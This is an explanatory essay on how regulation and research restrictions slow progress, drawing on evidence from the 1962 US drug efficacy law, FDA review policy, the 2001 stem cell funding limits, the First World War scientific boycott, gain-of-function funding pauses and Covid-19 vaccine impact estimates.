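The loss from slower progress is easiest to measure when a government has imposed a restriction. Economists first measured such a loss in detail for a 1962 U.S. law that required companies to prove a new medicine works before selling it.

The law followed the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in Europe had prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of their children were born with severely deformed limbs. The drug harmed few American children because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States, had not approved it. Congressional committees had already attacked drug companies over prices and advertising, but the bill, which passed unanimously, would probably not have become law without the disaster.

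The FDA already had the power to reject dangerous drugs like thalidomide before 1962. The main addition in the 1962 law was a requirement that companies prove their drugs were effective. The law also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. Companies now had to run longer trials and then wait for the FDA's decision.

### Fewer new drugs

The number of new medicines soon fell sharply. The economist Sam Peltzman examined the change in 1973, in what *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, describes as the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. His yearly averages separate drugs with a new active ingredient from new combinations of existing ones:

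| New drugs per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a new active ingredient | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

New active ingredients fell from an average of 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. New combinations had already fallen by about a third before 1963, so the law can't explain all of their decline. Development also became slower and more expensive. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, a new drug cost about $24 million to develop by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

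To find out whether patients had gained or lost from the law, Peltzman used sales of new drugs to estimate the consumer surplus they provided, and experts' evaluations to identify the drugs that did not work. He then compared the surplus that patients lost on effective drugs with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He found that the loss was much larger, and that the net effect was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) puts the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year and reports that the law did not reduce the proportion of new drugs that were ineffective.

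If the proportion of new drugs that were useless was the same before and after 1962, the law mainly reduced the total number of new drugs rather than filtering out bad ones. For example, if that proportion was one in ten, the law would have kept about nine useful drugs off the market for every useless one.

Innovation also slowed in Britain during the 1960s, so some of the American decline probably had causes other than regulation, such as a shortage of promising ideas. Economists who later compared the two industries found a smaller decline in Britain, which suggests that American regulation caused part of the fall. The comparison is imperfect, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and may have reduced their research when that became harder.

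Peltzman's method also has a weakness. Sales are a good measure of a drug's value only if doctors can tell which drugs work, and Congress passed the law partly because advertising misled doctors. The experts' evaluations partly correct for this. But trials also help doctors choose between drugs already on sale, a benefit that a comparison of new products would largely miss.

### The lag behind Britain

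Another way to measure the effect is to count the drugs that were available abroad but not in the United States. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the new drugs available in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. This difference became known as the drug lag.

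The lag was especially long for heart disease, the leading cause of death. The Cato Institute's *Rx more regulation or better therapies* notes that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while several were introduced in Britain. *The drug lag*, a later study covering 1977 to 1987, still found an average delay of 1.9 years. Heart drugs arrived 3.2 years later than in Britain, cancer drugs 2.9 years later, and drugs for infections 0.8 years later.

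Some of the missing drugs were probably near-copies of drugs that Americans already had, and others turned out to be harmful, so counting them doesn't show how many were worth having. Britain seems to have gained on balance despite the side effects, but it also monitored drugs more closely after they went on sale. Americans who waited could also learn from British patients' experience, which would not be possible if every country waited.

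### Faster reviews in exchange for fees

In 1992 Congress tried to shorten the wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency aims to decide on most of them within six to ten months. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effect of the first two rounds of the programme:

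| Effect of faster reviews | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gain to drug companies | $7 billion to $11 billion |
| Gain to consumers | $7 billion to $20 billion |
| Total gain | $14 billion to $31 billion |
| Total gain, converted to years of life | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Years of life lost to drugs later withdrawn | At most about 56,000 |

The last figure is meant as an extreme upper limit. It assumes that user fees caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

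The years of life gained are the gain in money, including company profits, divided by $100,000, not a count of patients who survived. Consumers' gains alone convert to between 70,000 and 200,000 years of life, still more than the possible loss of 56,000. But at $300,000 per year of life, even the total gain converts to only 47,000 to 103,000 years, and the lower end is below that loss. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, against a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion.

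The supposed upper limit may also be far too low, because it relies on patients, doctors and companies to report side effects to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. For Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues studied the records of a large Californian health plan and compared patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks nationwide. If 44 per cent were fatal and each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, the total loss was between 630,000 and 1 million years of life, at least twice the highest estimate of what faster reviews had gained. An FDA official objected that the estimated deaths were "not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model.

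Faster reviews did not necessarily cause this loss, because the FDA might also have approved Vioxx under the old system, but later. If Vioxx had arrived a year later and Merck had still withdrawn it in 2004, Americans would have avoided about a fifth of the harm, or 125,000 to 200,000 years of life. That is similar to the estimated gain from faster access to all the other drugs, so whether the programme did more good than harm could depend on what the FDA would have decided about Vioxx after a slower review.

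The evidence for looser rules is stronger for generic drugs, which are cheap copies of existing medicines. *Peltzman Revisited* found that after Congress renewed the generic user fees in 2017 and the FDA lowered barriers, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies discourage innovation, but the gains to consumers outweighed that loss. The safety risk is also smaller, because patients have already used the original drug for years.

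### Why deaths from delay are less visible

A regulator can approve a useless or harmful drug (a type I error) or reject one that works (a type II error). Delaying a drug that works has the same effect as rejecting it, but for a limited time.

Officials have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one, even if both mistakes would kill the same number of people. When a drug kills people, doctors can often trace the deaths to it, newspapers can print the victims' names, and Congress can question the officials who approved it. A patient who dies while a good heart drug awaits approval dies of heart disease, like many others, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. Vioxx was a partial exception because it caused heart attacks, which are so common that most of its victims could not be identified.

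Publishing estimates of the deaths caused by delayed drug approval has not always helped. An essay from the Cato Institute says policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to measure the harm both from approving dangerous drugs and from delaying beneficial ones. Patients with no approved treatment may also turn to untested ones, so some of the harm caused by delay can be mistaken for harm caused by too little regulation.

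### How strict a trial should be

In a typical trial, some patients get the new drug and others get a placebo or the existing treatment. A useless drug will sometimes do better by luck, so regulators require a result strong enough that a useless drug would achieve it only 2.5 per cent of the time. They use this threshold for mild and deadly diseases alike.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do patients the least harm. In an earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) write the expected harm, when the drug is equally likely to work or not, as

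½ × (N × c₁ × α + n × c₁) + ½ × (N × c₂ × β + n × γ × N × c₂)

The first bracket covers a drug that does not work. N is the number of people with the disease, c₁ is the harm from side effects per patient, and α is the chance that the trial leads to approval anyway. The n patients who take the drug during the trial also suffer the side effects. The second bracket covers a drug that works, where c₂ is the severity of the disease and β is the chance that the trial misses the benefit. The last term is the harm from waiting. Each additional patient lengthens the trial, and γ, set at 0.00004, is the share of the disease's total harm that this delay causes.

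To measure severity, they added the deaths from a disease to the years lived with disability and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Zero means no loss of health and one means death. The same method gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, which they used for every drug. They then chose the threshold and the trial size that together minimise the expected harm:

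| Disease | Severity | Best value of α | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5 per cent threshold is stricter than the best value for 20 of the 25 diseases studied. It is too lenient for the other five, which are common diseases that harm the average patient less than the side effects would. The published version puts the best value at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

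Pancreatic cancer shows why the best threshold can be so loose. About 22,670 Americans had the disease, so approving a useless drug would do 22,670 × 0.07, or about 1,590, units of harm, where one unit is as bad as one death. Rejecting an effective drug would do 22,670 × 0.71, or about 16,100. With 1,027 patients in each group, the chances of error and the expected harm after the trial are as follows:

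| | Threshold of 2.5% | Threshold of 27.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Expected harm if the drug is useless | 40 | 440 |
| Chance of missing an effective drug | 19% | 1.2% |
| Expected harm if the drug works | 3,080 | 200 |

The looser threshold adds 400 units of harm if the drug is useless and avoids almost 2,900 units if the drug works. A larger trial could keep the 2.5 per cent threshold and miss as few effective drugs as the looser one does, but it would need more than twice as many patients and so take longer.

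The exact threshold is much less certain than the conclusion that trials for deadly diseases should be less strict. The formula assumes that half of all drugs entering such trials work, and that an effective drug removes the whole burden of the disease. But drugs for pancreatic cancer often add only months of life. If only three in ten drugs worked, the best value of α would fall from 28 to about 11 per cent. If one in ten worked, or if an effective drug removed only a tenth of the disease's burden, it would be about 4 per cent, not far from the usual threshold.

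### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since the 1960s the FDA has generally required two successful trials, which is stricter than a single threshold implies. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5 per cent threshold but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. By the calculation above, this standard is too strict for all 25 diseases. Requiring two trials also means rejecting more drugs that work. If each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting that a drug works, the drug will pass both only 81 per cent of the time.

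In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that one main trial would normally be enough for approval. The change was smaller than it sounds, because Congress had allowed approvals based on one trial since 1997 and many recent drugs had only one, as BioPharma Dive reported. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the new default also covers common diseases and still requires some confirmatory evidence. Also in February, the agency published draft guidance on treatments designed for individual patients, for whom ordinary trials are seldom possible.

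Makary had also tried to shorten reviews. Under a voucher scheme announced in June 2025, the FDA aimed to decide on selected drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 won approval, several of them at least eight months early. The approvals included the first gene therapy for inherited deafness and a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. At least one, for a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as it would have under the FDA's existing fast track for cancer drugs, so the voucher may have saved patients no time. Companies could also qualify by making a drug in the United States or selling it cheaply, and neither criterion indicates how many people would die because of a delay. Critics suspected favouritism towards companies that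 had met President Trump's demands on prices.

Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the scheme, but the health department denies this. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency also seems to have stopped publishing its drug rejection letters. Those letters can help companies avoid mistakes that other applicants made.

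It is not always clear which of the new policies apply. AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises* notes that some were in effect while others existed only in press releases, speeches or podcasts. In a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Representative Diana DeGette complained that researchers could not tell what was official. She also criticised the FDA for contradicting its own advice by demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. That month the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. Jensen's *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026) reports that the FDA announced a more flexible approach to rare diseases in October. Diamantas's resignation took effect on December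 4, and HHS named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner, according to Bascom and Cooper's *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

A company that starts developing a drug now may not seek approval for years, so it has to guess which standard the drug will have to meet. That uncertainty can discourage research even when each change makes approval easier. Congress will have another chance to set the rules when it renews the user fees. In July testimony, Hwang (2026) described that renewal as upcoming.

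### Judging a technology before its effects are known

Any gatekeeper that decides whether people may use a new technology faces the same two errors. In the simplest case, it should approve the technology if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance that the technology is beneficial, B is the benefit if it is and H is the harm if it is not. If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, a chance slightly above 50 per cent is enough. If the harm would be a thousand times larger, the gatekeeper should be at least 99.9 per cent sure. A single standard for every technology will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others, as the 2.5 per cent threshold is for drugs.

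The possible harm from an approval depends partly on whether it can be reversed. Merck could withdraw Vioxx, and Britain could accept new drugs sooner because it watched them closely afterwards. Early approval followed by careful monitoring suits technologies whose damage appears gradually and stops when people stop using them, but not a method for making a dangerous virus, which nobody can withdraw once it is published.

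If a few rare mistakes cause most of the harm a regulator does, its typical decisions are weak evidence of its overall record. The FDA could have judged hundreds of drugs correctly and still have done more harm than good by approving Vioxx alone. Faster decisions would not recover all the value lost to strict rules, because some of that loss comes from drugs that companies never tried to develop.

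The FDA at least sees trial results before it rejects a drug, and the company can run another trial if it thinks the agency was wrong. A regulator enforcing a research ban would prevent anyone from producing that evidence, so its mistakes would be harder to discover and correct.

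## The 2001 limits on embryonic stem cell research and other restrictions on science

Drug approval rules apply to products that companies have already developed, but governments have also restricted research long before it led to any product. Economists have studied one such restriction in detail, the American limit on funding for human embryonic stem cell research.

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so researchers hoped to use them to treat disease. James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Their method destroyed the embryo, and since 1995 Congress had banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. According to *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), Thomson used money from a biotechnology company instead.

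On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal money to support research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. Federal money could not pay for making new lines or for studying any line made after that date. Companies, charities and states could still fund any of this work. The policy released federal money for the first time, since the Clinton administration had invited applications but made no grants. Many scientists still saw it as a restriction, because they had expected better terms and because mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines. Laboratories that studied both old and new lines had to keep the two physically separate. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he had limited his work in the field because it took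 time and resources from other research.

President Barack Obama reversed the policy on 9 March 2009, which opened federal funding to research on newer lines. NIH still cannot pay for deriving stem cells from embryos.

### How far American research fell behind

The United States was losing ground to other countries in many fields after 2001, so a fall in its share of stem cell research would not prove that the policy caused it. Furman and colleagues therefore compared stem cell research with a field that faced no new limits, RNA interference, which is a method of switching off individual genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, both had spread abroad at similar rates, and laboratories could not easily switch from one to the other.

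They began with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited them each year until 2007. Scientists usually cite the work they build on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-up research. In simplified form, the American shortfall is

shortfall = 1 − (S₂ / S₁) ÷ (R₂ / R₁)

where S is the number of American citations per foreign citation in stem cell research, R is the same ratio in RNA interference, and 1 and 2 stand for the periods before and after the policy. For example, if S fell by half while R stayed the same, the shortfall would be 50 per cent. The full calculation also allows for the age of each paper.

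As a check, Furman and colleagues repeated the comparison with papers that had appeared next to the stem cell papers in the same journals, and with papers on adult and animal stem cells. The last column of the table adds up the yearly shortfalls:

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 | Total, in years of expected American output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% | 59% | 29% | 2.8 |
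| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% | 2.2 |
| Other stem cells | 28% | 36% | None | 1.0 |

In the main comparison, American research was lowest in 2003, at 40 per cent of the expected level. It then recovered, and by 2007 the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

The comparison with other stem cells could overstate the gap if researchers switched from embryonic to adult cells, or understate it if the policy also held back work on other stem cells. Levine (2013) found some evidence of the second problem in a survey of American stem cell scientists, in which uncertainty about federal policy had also hurt those who worked with less controversial cells. Uncertainty may also explain the fall in 2001, since Bush did not announce the policy until August of that year, and his administration had already stopped reviewing grant applications for embryonic stem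 cell research.

The yearly estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 16 stem cell papers. The same method gives an American shortfall of 36 per cent in 1999, two years before the policy, although the gap had mostly closed by 2000.

A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant overall loss. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells it counted up to 2010, compared with 29 per cent of papers on other stem cells over the same years and 34 per cent of those on RNA interference. The findings of the two studies differ less than it seems, because Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, and most of the papers they counted came from later years, when Furman and colleagues found that American research was recovering.

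The comparison of shares may also understate the loss. Ten countries, including Germany and Japan, had tighter rules than the United States, and produced only 11 per cent of embryonic stem cell papers but 25 to 28 per cent of papers in the other two fields. Their low output should have raised the American share of embryonic stem cell papers. Without those countries, the United States produced 39 per cent of papers on embryonic stem cells, 40 per cent on other stem cells and 48 per cent on RNA interference. By that measure, the American share in embryonic stem cells was about the same as in other stem cell research but about a fifth lower than in RNA interference.

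### Foreign partners, donors and states

The richest universities recovered first. After the policy, output fell by about 33 per cent on average at the top 25 and by 46 per cent at other American institutions. The top 25 had almost fully recovered by 2004, but the others still had not by 2007. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for the field roughly matched federal funding, which was about $24 million in 2005.

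State money arrived too late to start the recovery but probably helped to sustain it. In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to fund projects. According to Vakili and colleagues, states provided $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what NIH spent on embryonic stem cells in 2008. However, Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the approved state money had become research grants by then. From about 2007, the number of papers rose quickly in states that had funded the work early and fell in states that never did. California accounted for 30 per cent of American papers.

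Other scientists worked with partners abroad. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone were affected more. Almost 30 per cent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. These co-authors came from countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as from countries with strict ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

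Some research moved abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists lost ground in deriving new cell lines, which federal money could not support, while scientists in permissive countries did more of it. In interviews for another study, researchers in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Because of this shift, the world lost less than the United States did. Furman and colleagues measured American work against foreign work, so the shortfall they calculated partly reflects faster foreign research.

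In 2007 laboratories in Japan and Wisconsin also found a substitute for the restricted cells by reprogramming ordinary human cells to behave much like embryonic ones. A study that tracks citations to early embryonic stem cell papers can easily miss this approach, and nobody knows whether the limits encouraged it. NIH now regards reprogrammed cells as a possible replacement for embryonic cells in some research. In January 2026 it stopped approving new embryonic lines while it reviews how useful they still are, though scientists can keep using approved ones. Randolph (2026), in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*, reports that a federation of biological societies has asked NIH to resume approvals. The pause should cause a smaller loss than the 2001 limits did, because scientists now have the substitute and hundreds of approved lines, but the loss will be larger for work that needs new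 embryonic lines.

### The boycott of German and Austrian scientists

A restriction can damage science without banning any kind of research. When the First World War began in 1914, Allied scientists lost contact with colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept scientists from the defeated countries out of international associations and many conferences until June 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how this split affected research in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*.

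Date stamps at Harvard's library show how much the First World War slowed the delivery of journals. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Germany sent 70 delegates to the world mathematics congress in 1912 but none in 1920 or 1924. The share of citations to recent work from enemy countries fell by about 85 per cent compared with citations to research from home. Citations to those countries' pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it.

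To see whether this reduced output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the other side's best research with fields that relied on research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on Germany. Before the war, 32 per cent of their citations to the most important research were to work from the opposing side, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914, scientists in a field as dependent as biochemistry published, on average, about 33 per cent fewer papers a year than scientists in a field like biology. The fields that had lost the most access had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

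The best research declined more than this figure suggests. Highly productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as less productive ones. In the most dependent fields, the estimated fall in papers that led to a Nobel Prize nomination was as large as the previous rate, so such papers almost disappeared. Nominations were very rare, so this estimate is less certain than the one for ordinary papers. Scientists in these fields also introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in American patents.

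The study cannot fully separate the effects of the boycott from those of the war. Scientists may have lost students to the army or turned to military work. But Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, who did much of the weapons research, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also found the decline within the United States, where no battles took place, though this evidence is weaker because it covers only 11 fields. The gap in citations was at least as large during the boycott as during the war, so peace alone did not restore the exchange of ideas.

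### Patents on engineered mice

Patents can restrict research by making a tool expensive or difficult to use. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont enforced strong patent rights over mice bred to develop cancer, which many laboratories wanted. Some scientists ignored or resisted its terms. In the late 1990s NIH made agreements that reduced academics' costs for using certain engineered mice.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used those agreements to study what the patents had prevented. It linked each type of mouse to the paper that first described it, then compared later research using mice covered by the agreements with research using similar mice that were not. Research on the newly accessible mice increased significantly, mainly because scientists tried a wider range of ideas. The published version adds that more new researchers entered the field.

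Weaker patent rights could also have discouraged scientists from creating new mice. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), describe the argument that a line of research earns money only once its applied stage is complete, so researchers may need to keep control of early discoveries. The agreements did not reduce the number of new types of mice, which suggests little support for that concern. But academics also work for recognition, so the result may not apply to a company that must recover the cost of developing a drug.

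The stem cell studies would probably miss much of this kind of loss. If a restriction pushes scientists towards similar, safer questions but they publish as many papers as before, counting papers shows no loss even though some discoveries never happen.

### The pause on dangerous virus experiments

The restrictions on virus research were instead meant to prevent accidents and misuse that could start a pandemic. Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen's abilities, for example by making a virus spread more easily. Two groups made headlines in 2012 for enabling H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that this work led to a year-long halt to H5N1 research.

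On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. HHS, the health department, said accidents at federal laboratories that year had led officials to reconsider the risks. It also said such work can help scientists judge which viruses might cause a pandemic and prepare treatments. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reports that the government also asked researchers with non-federal funding to pause voluntarily.

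NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after just over three years. After that, a panel of experts had to assess the safety, benefits and ethics of the riskiest proposals before HHS considered them, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place, and to end it in countries of concern such as China.

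There is no established estimate of how much research the 2014 pause or the 2025 order prevented or delayed. Even a count of missing papers would be hard to interpret, because a paper explaining how to make a virus more contagious could help both vaccine developers and attackers. The loss from the pause would have been small if the affected laboratories resumed their projects in 2018 with the same staff, but larger if young scientists had already chosen other fields.

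### What determines the size of the loss

The loss depends first on how much of the work can move. Suppose that the restricted country would have done a share s of the world's research in a field, that the restriction stops a share f of that research for d years, and that scientists elsewhere take over a share m of what was stopped. The world then loses

s × f × d × (1 − m)

years of research. In the stem cell case, Americans wrote at most about half of the follow-up papers before the policy took effect. The largest estimate in the table, 2.8 years of American output, is therefore at most 1.4 years of the world's research. It falls to 0.7 years if foreign scientists took over half of the lost work.

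The effect of research moving abroad depends on the purpose of the restriction. Americans who did not want their taxes to pay for the destruction of embryos got what they wanted even if the work continued in Israel or with private money in California. But an engineered virus could spread from any country, so moving an experiment abroad preserves the research without removing the danger, and may increase the danger if the new laboratory is less careful.

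Multiplying the yearly loss by the length of a restriction can misstate the total, because the length also affects how well scientists adapt and recover. Stem cell researchers needed about three years to find other money and set up separate laboratories, so a one-year limit might have ended before they could adapt, while a longer one gave them time to work around it. When scientists have no such alternative, a longer restriction can make recovery harder. The fields that lost access to German research were still behind in 1930, perhaps because scientists had missed years of training and contacts that a late delivery of journals could not replace.

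The breadth of a restriction matters for the same reason. The stem cell policy limited one source of cells, and scientists could use older lines or later make substitutes. The boycott let the scientists it affected study anything, but it cut them off from much of the best work in every field. That breadth may be why its effects lasted longer, although the war makes a direct comparison unreliable.

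It is also hard to tell whether the missing discoveries were lost or only delayed. By 2007 American stem cell research was close to its expected yearly level, but Furman and colleagues did not find a later surplus to make up for the earlier shortfall. Other scientists may still have made the same discoveries later.

None of these studies measures lives saved or income gained, and the number of missing papers can be a poor guide to both. That number probably understates the damage from the boycott, which hurt the best scientists most, and may overstate the damage from the stem cell policy, since the leading universities recovered first. All the restrictions were partial, local or easy to get around, so a worldwide ban would likely have larger effects than these studies measured.

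## Covid-19 vaccines and the cost of slowing defensive technology

Restrictions on dangerous research can also slow defensive technology, which protects against attack, disease or accident. Vaccines and disease surveillance both depend on the study of dangerous viruses. A ban on such study could make a pandemic less likely, but leave people waiting longer for a vaccine when one came. It would save lives on balance only if

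Δp × D > p × m × L

where Δp is the amount by which the ban lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic and D is the number of people a pandemic would kill. On the other side, p is the yearly chance that remains, m is the number of months by which the ban delays a vaccine, and L is the number of people who die for each month of delay. The Covid-19 pandemic provides the best evidence about L.

### Decades of research before a one-year vaccine

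Biologists identified messenger RNA (mRNA) in 1961. It carries instructions from genes to the parts of the cell that make proteins, so an mRNA vaccine can get the body to make a harmless piece of a virus and learn to recognise the virus. In 1990 American researchers injected mRNA into mice, and the animals' muscles made the protein it carried instructions for. But the molecule broke down quickly and caused inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania reported that changing one of mRNA's building blocks largely prevented the inflammation, a discovery that later won them a Nobel Prize. Other researchers spent decades developing tiny fat particles that could carry such molecules into cells.

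After the SARS outbreak of 2003, virologists studying coronaviruses focused on the spike protein, which these viruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if it shows the body the shape it has before entry. By 2017, researchers working on MERS, a related disease, had found a way to hold the protein in that shape. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, vaccine designers could start immediately. The first person outside a trial received a vaccine on 8 December that year. Vaccine development normally takes a decade or more, according to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026).

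A censor worried about pandemics would have had little reason to stop the mRNA research, which needed no dangerous viruses. Lack of interest was a greater threat. Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants, and her university demoted her in 1995. A budget cut that spared only the most popular proposals would have endangered her work more than a safety rule would have.

Coronavirus research was more exposed to restrictions. Vaccine developers needed to know how these viruses enter human cells, and they needed animals that could catch the diseases. The 2014 US funding pause initially covered projects to develop mice for MERS research, though NIH soon exempted several. But researchers could stabilize the spike protein's shape without using live virus. Unlike a ban on all coronavirus research, a narrow rule against making viruses more dangerous would probably have spared most of the research that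 vaccine designers used in 2020.

The disputed origin of the pandemic complicates this comparison. Some American intelligence agencies think a laboratory accident is the more likely cause, while others favour natural spread from animals. If an accident caused the pandemic, a ban might have prevented the deaths, whereas the vaccines could only reduce their number.

Without mRNA, the world would still have had Covid-19 vaccines, because British, Chinese and Russian developers produced some by other methods at about the same time, but those vaccines would have saved fewer lives. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) found in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that each dose prevented more deaths in richer countries, partly because those countries had more of the highly effective mRNA vaccines. The number of deaths that all Covid-19 vaccines prevented is therefore an upper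 limit on how many more people would have died without mRNA.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Estimates of that number differ more than tenfold for the same period:

| Estimate | Period | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, from official Covid deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million |
| Watson and colleagues, from excess deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 million |
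| Ioannidis and colleagues, before the Omicron variant | To November 2021 | 1.1 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, whole period | To October 2024 | 2.5 million |

Watson and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to the deaths in each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to estimate how readily the virus was spreading at each point in time. They then reran the model with the same rates of spread but no vaccines, and counted the additional deaths. Because many countries record deaths poorly, they also fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. About four-fifths of the benefit came from protecting vaccinated people directly, and the rest from slower spread and less crowded hospitals.

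Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, used no model of how the virus spreads. For each age group they multiplied four numbers:

deaths prevented = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × death rate if infected × effectiveness of the vaccine

They assume that 46 per cent of the world's 598 million people in their sixties were vaccinated before any infection and before Omicron. About 20 per cent of these people would otherwise have caught the virus in that period, 0.5 per cent of those infected would have died, and the vaccine prevented 75 per cent of deaths. Multiplying these figures gives about 209,000 deaths prevented, slightly more than the published 195,000. Changing one assumption at a time moves the worldwide total of deaths prevented over the whole period between 1.4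 and 4.0 million.

Vaccine effectiveness can explain little of the disagreement, since raising it from 75 to 100 per cent would add only a third to the early figure. The death rate matters much more. At the rates Ioannidis and colleagues use, infecting everyone on Earth once with the early virus would have killed about 15 million people. By Watson and colleagues' lower estimate, 18 million people would have died in a single year without vaccines.

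Those death rates fit the official figures fairly well. Ioannidis and colleagues assume that 44 per cent of the world had caught the virus by November 2021, which would imply about 6.5 million deaths if people of all ages were equally likely to catch it. Watson and colleagues' model, fitted to official counts, gives about 5.5 million deaths by that December. But their figure for excess deaths is 18 million, more than the death rates would allow even if everyone had caught the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that global calculations of excess deaths are extremely uncertain, and for many countries the figures are model estimates. Still, every group that has made such estimates finds far more deaths than governments reported, so the death rates are probably too low.

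Watson and colleagues' estimate is probably too high. Countries such as Britain relaxed their restrictions because most people had been vaccinated, and the virus then spread more easily. The model keeps that faster spread in its scenario without vaccines, where governments would probably have kept restrictions and frightened people would have stayed at home. Some of the vaccines' benefit was therefore probably shorter lockdowns rather than fewer deaths.

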